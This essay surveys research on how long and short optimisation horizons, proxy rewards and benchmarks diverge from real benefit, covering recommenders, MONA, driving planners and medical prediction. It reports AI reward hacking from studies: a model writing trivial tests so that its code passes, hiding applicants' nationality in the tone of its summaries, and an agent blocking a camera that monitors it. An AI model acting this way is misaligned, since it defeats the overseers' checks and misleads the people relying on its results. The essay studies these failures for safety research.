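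The good agreement at Netflix may not hold for a system that optimises heavily for a short-term measure. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where engagement on day 7 had predicted engagement on day 60 in past experiments. A team could raise day-7 engagement by sending a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. Most changes in past experiments would not have targeted the measure so directly, but an optimiser searching for day-7 gains could easily find this one.

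### Harm that arrives late, builds slowly or falls on others

The timing of a penalty can matter as much as its size. In the opening example, the 30 daily penalties of 0.1 add up to 3. If the full penalty arrives on day 30 instead, a 14-day test misses it and measures +1 rather than −0.4. With γ = 0.9, the action is worth +0.87, and with γ = 0.99 it is worth −1.22. Monthly subscriptions can create this kind of delay because dissatisfied customers may not cancel until their next renewal date.

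Other harms begin at once but build slowly. Sigerson and colleagues report that when social media platforms change how they rank content, the effect on daily active users takes around a month to reach half its eventual size. If it follows an exponential curve, the share of the effect visible after t days is

1 − 2^(−t/30).

This gives about 15% after a week and 28% after two weeks. Detecting an effect at 15% of its full size would also take about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect with the same confidence, because the number of users required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size.

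*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports slow changes over a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday. The researchers made some versions warmer and more inclined to build a relationship, and others colder and more formal. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and more steeply with the warmer versions, though much of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

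The warmer chatbots were no more helpful, and four weeks of conversations brought no measurable benefit to people's mental or social health, though the trial does not show that they caused harm either. First impressions overestimated how much people would like a warm chatbot after a month. A company that trained on ratings from first conversations would therefore give warmth too much weight and would have no data on the attachment that developed later.

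Retraining can make an effect last longer than the change that caused it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that showed a random group of users videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed. The videos ran between 1 and 5 a.m. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% compared with the control group, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign revealed an interest in celebrity videos that the recommender had underestimated, so it kept recommending related videos. Measuring use only during the campaign would have missed this lasting effect. If the platform had judged the campaign by use alone, it would have considered it a success, although the purpose was to help people sleep.

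Some actions harm people outside the interaction, and an objective that counts only the user will miss that harm even over a longer horizon. Suppose an action gives its user 1 but makes 30 other people lose 0.1 each. A platform tests it on half its users, each of whom takes the action once, and the harm is spread evenly across everyone. The average loss is 1.5 per person in both groups. The test group ends up at −0.5 and the control group at −1.5, so the measured benefit is 1. If the platform launches the feature for everyone, each person gains 1 and loses 3, a net loss of 2.

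Hohnhold and colleagues note that experiments that assign users to groups do not capture effects on advertisers and publishers. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that tests replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones measured effects on viewers but not on the people who posted or on other users. Hindsight feedback has the same limitation when it comes only from the user. If a flattering chatbot makes someone less willing to apologise to a partner, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest it can, some of the harm falls on the partner, who may never have used the chatbot and has no way to rate it.

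## Does a longer horizon close the gap?

A longer horizon makes an objective count delayed losses, such as users who leave weeks after a run of bad search results, but also later gains, whatever produces them. A recommender that maximises viewing over a year can gain by finding videos people like or by changing what they like. An agent whose reward is measured by a sensor can do its task well, or spend a few steps interfering with the sensor and collect more reward from then on. If changing people's tastes or interfering with the sensor lowers reward at first, only a system that looks ahead has an incentive to do it.

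### When the system can change what people want

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward function depends on their "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob at first rates the content at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100.

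Recommenders usually record engagement as it happens, so the reward at each step reflects whatever Bob wants at that moment. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him the content at every step earns −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. With discounting, the return is

−100 + 100(γ + γ² + …) = −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ),

which is positive once γ exceeds 0.5, an effective horizon of 2 steps.

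Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions, when the system can switch the person from the first to the second but not back. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the switch than it ever could before, every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. This holds however much reward the system loses at first, because the higher average eventually makes up for the loss.

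Other kinds of influence increase reward only over a short horizon. Clickbait raises engagement at once but erodes trust, so a system that optimizes only for the next step always chooses it, while one that optimizes further ahead does not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also lets a system learn forms of influence that take many steps, so no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

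Developers could instead change which preferences count. If only Bob's final preferences count, the objective rewards converting him even when the system looks just one step ahead, because he will approve afterwards. Hindsight feedback has the same weakness wherever advice can change what people want. If only his initial preferences count, the system leaves him alone, but it would keep feeding conspiracy theories to someone who already believed them and might have changed his mind. The paper compares eight such objectives and finds that all of them either risk rewarding unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. The most cautious accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

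The mathematics doesn't determine which preferences should count. The same numbers could describe someone who hates exercise at first but loves it after taking it up, and most people would call that influence helpful.

### A recommender that shifts tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short and long horizons on simulated users. These users' tastes drifted towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

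The researchers scored each recommender's choices against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Two of the recommenders maximised only the first score. To penalise shifting users' tastes, the other two maximised all three scores with equal weight.

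| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With engagement as the only objective, the long horizon increased engagement but gave worse results on the other two measures. It did best on both of those measures when the objective included them. A longer horizon made each recommender better at achieving its objective, which helped only when that objective accounted for the shift in tastes.

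These figures don't measure how much real recommenders change people's tastes, because the researchers chose a setting in which the incentive would be visible. The penalty also applies to any departure from the reference tastes, including one that a user would welcome.

A company would have to train such a recommender on a learned model of its users. When the researchers did this, the model overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's combined score as 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. For the penalised one, the estimate was 15.15 and the true score was 15.52. Model exploitation would produce this pattern, though the model still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

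### Treating means as ends

A long horizon can also magnify a small mistake in the reward, even if nobody's preferences change. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study proxies that reward a step towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Their example has three states. In the common and intermediate states, the system can stay or move.

| State | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step | Result of moving on |
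|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | Reaches the intermediate state with probability ε; otherwise no change |
| Intermediate | −1 | 1 | Reaches the goal |
| Goal | M | M | Returns to the common state |

Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. A system that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Each cycle earns a true reward of 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Its proxy reward is 21/102, or about 0.21 per step. A system that stops at the intermediate state earns a proxy reward of 1 per step and a true reward of −1, the worst possible average. Maximising the average proxy reward therefore leads to the worst policy. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate state has the same effect.

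A system with a shorter horizon would not make this mistake. The table compares the discounted proxy returns of a system that starts in the intermediate state:

| Effective horizon | Always moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 20.4 | 10 |
| 20 steps | 23.4 | 20 |
| 100 steps | 40.6 | 100 |

The better choice switches at a horizon of about 24 steps. Below that, the 20 points at the goal outweigh a short run of single points. With more steps, the small reward for staying adds up, and the long wait in the common state makes leaving less worthwhile.

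Marklund and colleagues measure the mistake by how far the proxy has shifted from reward towards value. The value of a state, V, is the total reward the best policy will collect from that state onwards, relative to its long-run average. Counting the common state as 0, the intermediate state has a value of 18.6 and the goal 19.8. The intermediate state is therefore unpleasant to be in but nearly as valuable as the goal. A proxy r̂ has degree of conflation β if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

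(1 − β)r + βV,

where r is the true reward. The proxy in the example has a β of about 0.10, and about 0.06 would be enough to make staying the better choice. When ε and 1/M are both small, the threshold is roughly ε + 1/M.

The main theorem states that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. For β = 0.1, the proof requires M to be above 900 and ε below 1/30, but the failure at M = 20 shows that the problem can begin at a much smaller M.

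The theorem covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same sensitivity in other environments that meet two conditions:

- Some states offer a high reward, but the system cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and are easy to visit often, but their own reward is well below average.

They illustrate the conditions with an imagined AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. A proxy might reward each short success, but a cured patient leaves and provides no more rewards. The highest-scoring policy could then be to repeat the one-minute exercise forever. A provider would probably notice and correct this, but the reward might still encourage the system to stop at another intermediate step.

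### How learning from choices can cause the error

People often choose something because of what it will lead to. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to stay healthy. The usual method for learning a reward from comparisons assumes that people score a stretch of behaviour by adding up the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also add the value of the state in which the stretch ends.

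Suppose each comparison is between two single moves from the same state. Both moves include the same starting reward, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two end states. The usual method treats these values as rewards. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, it learns a reward equal to V plus a constant, so it conflates reward and value completely. In the three-state example with ε = 1/100, this learned reward leads to the worst policy for any M above about 1.01. With longer stretches of behaviour, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the failure.

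Something similar happened when researchers used human feedback to train an agent on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the learned reward gave it credit for being close to the key.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a remedy that fits a reward function and a value function to people's choices at the same time, so that the value function can account for choices based on what comes next. When developers write the reward by hand, they can reward progress and penalize going back by the same amount, so that going in circles yields no net reward. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example a small remaining error is enough to cause misalignment.

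### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

V is a good guide to the next step, but it leads to very bad results when used as a reward and summed over many steps. From the intermediate state, moving leads to a state worth 19.8 and staying leads to one worth 18.6, so a system that considers only the value of the next state will move. Rewarding a means to an end does harm here only because the system can collect the reward repeatedly.

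Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that works in a similar way. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. For action a in state s, the reward is

r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training raises this sum one step at a time and ignores the rewards of later steps. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

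MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the high return. For example, an agent might weaken a test in one step and exploit the weakness in the next. Under MONA, the reward for the second step does not reinforce the first.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let later rewards affect the training of earlier steps.

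In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated the tests for correctness, and the code's score depended mainly on how many of the tests it passed. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, and code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the training reward but better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

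In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide whether to approve it. The researchers set up the task so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality but signaled it through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

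The third is a small grid called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, so blocking the camera to push in a second box raises its score if this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. A one-step agent with accurate approval did the task properly, but agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed, but at some horizons it still did well without blocking the camera.

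### What the overseer has to foresee

The result of the programming experiment depended partly on how the second model scored tests. If it had given trivial and thorough tests the same score, MONA would have given the agent no incentive to favour thorough ones. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that the second model was instructed to judge correctness but probably also gave more comprehensive tests higher scores. Lindner considers this a fair stand-in for a person who finds trivial tests odd without knowing how an agent could exploit them. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

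An overseer can also be wrong about the future. Filan raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer approves the first paragraph because they expect the book to sell well, without realising that the finished book would be propaganda for AI. The system then has an incentive to begin the propaganda even though it optimises only one step at a time.

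Checking what actually happens next, instead of imagining it, can bring back the incentive that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by basing approval of the summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to it. They cite this result as a danger of hindsight feedback, the approach used in RLHS. They would leave one-step problems such as sycophancy to other methods.

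In principle, approval is safest when the overseer judges whether an action would help if the overseer finished the task personally. This rules out any plan the overseer could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the action looks if the agent continues the task, still without seeing what the agent does next.

With either form, the agent won't learn good strategies whose benefits the overseer cannot see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. AlphaGo didn't need MONA's protection, because Go has an exact rule for who wins. Farquhar and colleagues argue that giving up such strategies is worthwhile when outcomes are hard to measure and a bad strategy could do serious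 harm. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

Companies would usually have to replace a perfect overseer with a learned one. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. Approval was the difference between the two predictions.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
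|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released. Heath trained the agent in the third row for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

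### Which errors remain

A hypothetical choice for the video service shows how the three approaches differ. The service can recommend clickbait that reduces the viewer's trust in the service, a tutorial with no later effects, or an outrage series that gives the viewer a habit they would not have wanted. The overseer judges the later effects by the viewer's present wishes.

| Video | Minutes tonight | Change in viewing over the next 30 evenings | Overseer's estimate of later benefit |
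|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 10 | −30 | −30 |
| Tutorial | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Outrage series | 4 | +60 | −20 |

A service that counts only tonight's minutes chooses clickbait. One that counts all 31 evenings equally chooses the outrage series, with a total of 64 minutes. One that adds the overseer's estimate to tonight's minutes chooses the tutorial, which scores 6, against −20 and −16 for the other two. But that last service chooses clickbait if the overseer fails to foresee the loss of trust, and the outrage series if the overseer takes the extra viewing as a sign of satisfaction.

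A short horizon ignores delayed harms and does not prevent hacks that earn reward immediately. Some learners in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests showed that setting the discount factor to 0 may not even make a system truly short-sighted. A long horizon accounts for delayed harms, but it gives the system reasons to change people or measurements and lets small errors in the reward accumulate. If the system plans with a learned world model, a longer horizon may also exceed the safe horizon for that model. Far-sighted approval removes the incentive to prepare a hack for later, but the system then depends on what the overseer can foresee and has a reason to make each step look better than it is.

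A longer horizon is most useful when the delayed harm eventually lowers the measured reward and the system has little power to change the user or the measurement. Bing's count of sessions per user meets these conditions fairly well, because people who get bad results come back less often. Approval is a more attractive reward for a companion chatbot that can make its users more dependent, because over a longer horizon their return visits would count as success.

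Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version of MONA that combines the two, optimising real rewards over a fixed number of steps and using approval for everything after that. In either version, the length of a step matters as much as the number of steps. An agent that works for ten hours before the overseer reviews anything can weaken its tests and exploit them within a single step, and MONA does not prevent this. Developers would have to divide the work into pieces small enough for the overseer to judge.

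## Why do benchmarks often miss the divergence?

Before releasing a system, developers usually run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A system can score well and still serve people badly. The benchmark may replay fixed data, so the system's mistakes don't affect what it sees next. It may stop sooner than real use does, or reward the same proxy that training rewarded. It may average results across everyone, which can hide harm to a minority, or fail to score the behaviour that went wrong. Much of the best evidence comes from self-driving cars, because researchers have scored the same driving systems both on recorded data (open loop) and in tests where the system's actions affect what happens next (closed loop).

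### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a system learns to drive by imitating recordings of a human driver. An open-loop test shows it one recorded moment at a time and compares its choice with the human's. If it steers badly at one moment, the next moment still comes from the recording, with the car in the middle of its lane. In a closed loop, the same error would move the car slightly to one side. The recordings contain few examples of that position, so the system is more likely to make another mistake.

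Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in situations the human driver encounters, and let T be the number of steps. An open-loop test finds εT mistakes per run on average. In the worst closed-loop case, the first mistake takes the system into unfamiliar situations and it does badly at every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 then causes T bad steps, one at step 2 causes T − 1, and so on. The chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

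ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2.

This grows with the square of T. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a well-known version in 2010, in which the imitator's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most εT². Their bound is about twice as large because ε is an average over the run, so the mistakes could all come at the start.

With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step and T = 100 steps, the open-loop test averages 0.1 mistakes per run, or 99.9% accuracy. The worst closed-loop case averages about 5 bad steps per run, within Ross and Bagnell's limit of 10. If the task is ten times as long, open-loop accuracy is still 99.9%, but the worst closed-loop case averages about 368 bad steps out of 1,000.

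Real systems often recover from mistakes. If this system takes 5 steps on average to return to familiar situations, each mistake leads to about 5 bad steps. The expected total is then about 0.5 bad steps over 100 steps and 5 over 1,000, so it grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. An open-loop test never puts the system in a position it has to recover from, so a system that recovers and one that doesn't would both score 99.9%.

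### Accurate forecasts and poor driving

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found a conflict between open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score compares the path a planner predicts for the next 8 seconds with the path the human driver took. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds and loses points for collisions, leaving the road or making too little progress. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

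| Planner | How it works | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | A neural network predicts the human's path | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | Fixed rules keep a safe distance from the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based plans and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with a learned change to the later part of the path | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of the planners tested, although its only inputs were the centre line of its route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. In one scenario, it predicted the human's lane correctly, but within half a second of simulated driving it was extrapolating its own errors, and it eventually left the road. IDM, a method more than twenty years old, stayed on the road throughout the same scenario but lost open-loop points because it chose a different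 lane from the human in the recording.

PDM-Hybrid shows that an open-loop score may have little to do with how well a planner drives. The controller that moves the simulated car uses only the first 2 seconds of a plan, so Dauner and colleagues trained a network to adjust only the part after that. This raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 and left the closed-loop score at 92. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which required good results on both.

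### Where driving benchmarks stand now

Newer open-loop tests score the consequences of a plan instead of its distance from the human's path. *NAVSIM* (2024) takes a recorded scene, lets the planner plan once, and simulates the next 4 seconds. The score is

(no collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress)/12.

A plan that causes a serious crash scores zero, even if the ride is comfortable. The other cars follow their recorded paths no matter what the tested car does.

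Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop results with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 simulated routes and reactive traffic. For seven planners, the rank correlation between distance from the human's path and closed-loop score was −0.36. Smaller distances are better, so a perfect measure would give −1. With so few planners, the result could easily be chance. For eight planners with NAVSIM scores, the correlation between those scores and Bench2Drive scores was 0.90, and 25 of the 28 pairs of planners ranked in the same order on both benchmarks.

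Two of the three misordered pairs involved the planner SafeDrive. It had the best NAVSIM results for collisions, staying on the road and safety margin, and came third overall, but it was only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which NAVSIM barely penalises. Their data fit this explanation poorly, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than the two planners that ranked below it there but above it on Bench2Drive, and the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately from the main score. Closed-loop scores also vary by about 5 points between runs of the same planner, and SafeDrive trailed those two by 7 and 9 points, so noise may account for some of the difference.

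The length of a test matters as well as whether the loop is closed. Wang and colleagues describe a planner that drives slightly too slowly, which might lower its score by 2% on a 4-second NAVSIM test. Over a route lasting several minutes, the car could miss a green light, wait through a red one, fall further behind and run out of time. They call this the snowball effect and present it as a plausible mechanism, but they did not test it. A 4-second closed-loop test would also be too short to reveal it, just as a two-week product test is too short to show that users leave after two months.

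Some current benchmarks combine recorded scenes with feedback. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced the second version of NAVSIM because the first version always started from situations that a competent human had driven into. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how the new version generates follow-up views that depend on the planner's first decision. The same paper also describes AlpaSim, which renders realistic camera images as the car drives, so a planner can be tested in a full closed loop without the artificial look of a game engine.

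### When the test repeats the training objective

PDM-Open was trained to reduce the distance between its predicted path and the human driver's, and the open-loop test measured much the same distance. Its score of 86 therefore shows mainly that training succeeded. Testing on new recordings would show whether the planner had memorised the old ones, but not that the distance was a poor measure of driving.

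Closing the loop does not remove this problem. PDM-Closed chooses among its 15 plans with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score, so its score of 92 may partly reflect that similarity. A benchmark that measures the proxy R̂ cannot detect the wrong-reward gap, however realistic its dynamics are. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o had the same weakness, because it measured user approval, which was also part of the training reward.

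World models for robots show how far such a score can be from usefulness. Many of these models generate video, and a common way to test them is to rate it. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, scored 14 models on 16 measures of video quality and averaged the results. They also tested whether the models could help robots. The average video score had these correlations with other results:

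| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| People's ratings of the videos | 0.825 |
| Usefulness of the videos as training data for a robot | 0.600 |
| Success when the model plans the robot's actions | 0.360 |

The last two figures are uncertain because the robot tests covered only six models and two tasks. Even the best planning results were poor, with success rates of 20% on one task and 35% on the other, compared with 77% and 66% for a robot policy that chose actions directly. Developers could rely on the video score to find a model that makes attractive videos, but not one that helps a robot pick up a bottle.

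*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots and related systems. All 34 in its category for world-model evaluation are open loop, partly because the paper puts benchmarks that carry out a world model's predictions in a separate category. But that category has only four members, including WorldArena. Another 113 benchmarks are closed loop, but these generally score whatever policy a developer submits, without testing whether a world model improved it.

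### What a closed-loop test of world models found

One of the four exceptions is the benchmark in *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). An agent proposes several plans, a world model generates a view of what each would lead to, and the agent carries out the plan that looks best. It then observes the result and plans again. *World-in-World* compares the agent with and without the world model.

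| Task | No world model | Best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 50.27% | 64.79% |
| Finding the place shown in a photograph | 35.42% | 46.53% |
| Answering questions about a building (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The last column shows the best of several models for each task, so it overstates what a typical model would add. On the recognition task, all 17 versions tested beat the agent alone, and the weakest reached 55.35%. On the robot-arm task, none of the five models used without further training beat the agent alone. The best result after training was 2 percentage points higher, or about 4 more successes in 200 attempts. Predicting how a room looks from another angle is evidently easier than predicting what happens when a gripper touches an object.

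Better-looking video did not reliably produce better results. Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, makes attractive clips but follows text prompts rather than precise movements, and it raised recognition to 58.26%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 60.98% after training on recordings of actions and their results. The same kind of training raised Wan2.1 to 62.61%. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) makes the general point that a plausible predicted future is of limited use for planning if it doesn't match the action.

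Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality. They measured controllability by how closely the predicted view matched the real view after an action, and it rose with the success rate. This measure is also open-loop, so, as with NAVSIM, fixed data was more informative once the researchers scored something the decision depended on. The pattern has exceptions, since the best recognition result came from Runway Gen4, a commercial model that follows text prompts and received no extra training.

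### Averages that hide a minority

A benchmark's average score can rise while results get much worse for some users. Suppose a new chatbot scores 1 point higher with 98% of users and 20 points lower with the other 2%. The average rises by 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 points. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including nobody from the harmed group. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in a group that made up 2% of users, and general safety benchmarks did not detect it.

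Easy cases can hide failures in the same way. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* notes that benchmarks based on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings, contain too many simple scenes, such as driving straight ahead. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a small network achieved a leading open-loop score on nuScenes using the car's own speed and acceleration. The network had no camera input, so it could not have detected a pedestrian. Predicting that the car will continue at roughly the same speed works most of the time, and the average score gives little weight to the moments when continuing would be disastrous.

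Reporting results by group helps only if developers know which groups to separate. The users in Williams and colleagues' experiment differed in how they responded to harmful encouragement, so breaking results down by age or language would not have separated them.

### Predictions that stay accurate by causing harm

A benchmark that scores accuracy can mislead, even on data from actual use, if the predictions affect the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital wants to give it to fewer dying patients. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer receive radiotherapy,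 even though they are the ones who would have benefited, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

Medical researchers often measure such a model by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

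The AUC can rise as patients do worse. In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 50% survive with radiotherapy but only 30% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model correctly learns survival rates of 70% and 50% from the old records. The hospital then stops treating anyone whose predicted survival is below 60%.

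The opposite can happen when doctors give extra treatment to high-risk patients. Suppose half of a group has a 10% risk of a heart attack and the other half has a 30% risk. A model identifies the high-risk half, and a drug then cuts their risk to 15%.

| Policy | AUC before | AUC after | Outcome before | Outcome after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours | 0.60 | 0.70 | 60% survive | 50% survive |
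| Give the drug to high-risk patients | 0.66 | 0.56 | 20% have a heart attack | 12.5% have a heart attack |

The first model seems to improve because withholding treatment makes the two groups more different, while the second seems to get worse because successful treatment makes them more alike. A hospital that relied on the AUC would keep the harmful policy and might abandon the helpful one.

Calibration, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, is more informative. The first model predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 30% do after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if it had no effect on outcomes, either because it changed no one's treatment or because it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference.

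Retraining would remove even this warning. If the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the model will correctly predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours. That is still below the 60% threshold, so the hospital keeps withholding treatment and 30% of these patients still survive. The model is performatively stable, with good calibration and a higher AUC than at the start. The new records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so they cannot show that radiotherapy would help.

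*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital stops offering ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and this rules out people with severe lung failure who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital might never find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withhold treatment from someone who would have died anyway, the death looks the same in the records as one that treatment would have prevented.

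Van Amsterdam and colleagues used only mathematics and simulated data, so their work does not show how often hospitals make this mistake. Their theorems assume that the model considers one yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. But doctors do use the kind of policy they describe, such as using prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. In the simulations, the AUC of harmful policies stayed the same or rose, in some cases by more than 0.1, without unusually large treatment effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance.

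### Behaviour that nobody scored

A benchmark can also miss a problem that no part of its score measures, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy and with the combined features that SpecBench's visible tests left out. Similarly, the first version of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, did not measure whether a planner obeyed traffic lights, so a planner could run a red light and keep a full score if, for 4 seconds, it stayed on the road and did not hit or come close to anything. The second version added traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. It also removes the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene, which allows sensible exceptions but may also let a planner copy a bad habit without losing points.

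Some benchmarks keep measures that no longer distinguish between systems. Wang and colleagues compared eight planners on NAVSIM, and all eight scored at least 99.9% for comfort. They found that multiplying only the scores for collisions, staying on the road and progress ranked the planners as well as the full formula did. They warn against concluding that the other measures are useless, since a future planner might differ on them.

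### When a fixed benchmark is good enough

Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, and they sometimes predict closed-loop results well. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from the self-driving company Waymo, found that as models were trained with more computing power, their open-loop results improved along a smooth curve and their closed-loop failures fell along a similar curve. The report concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

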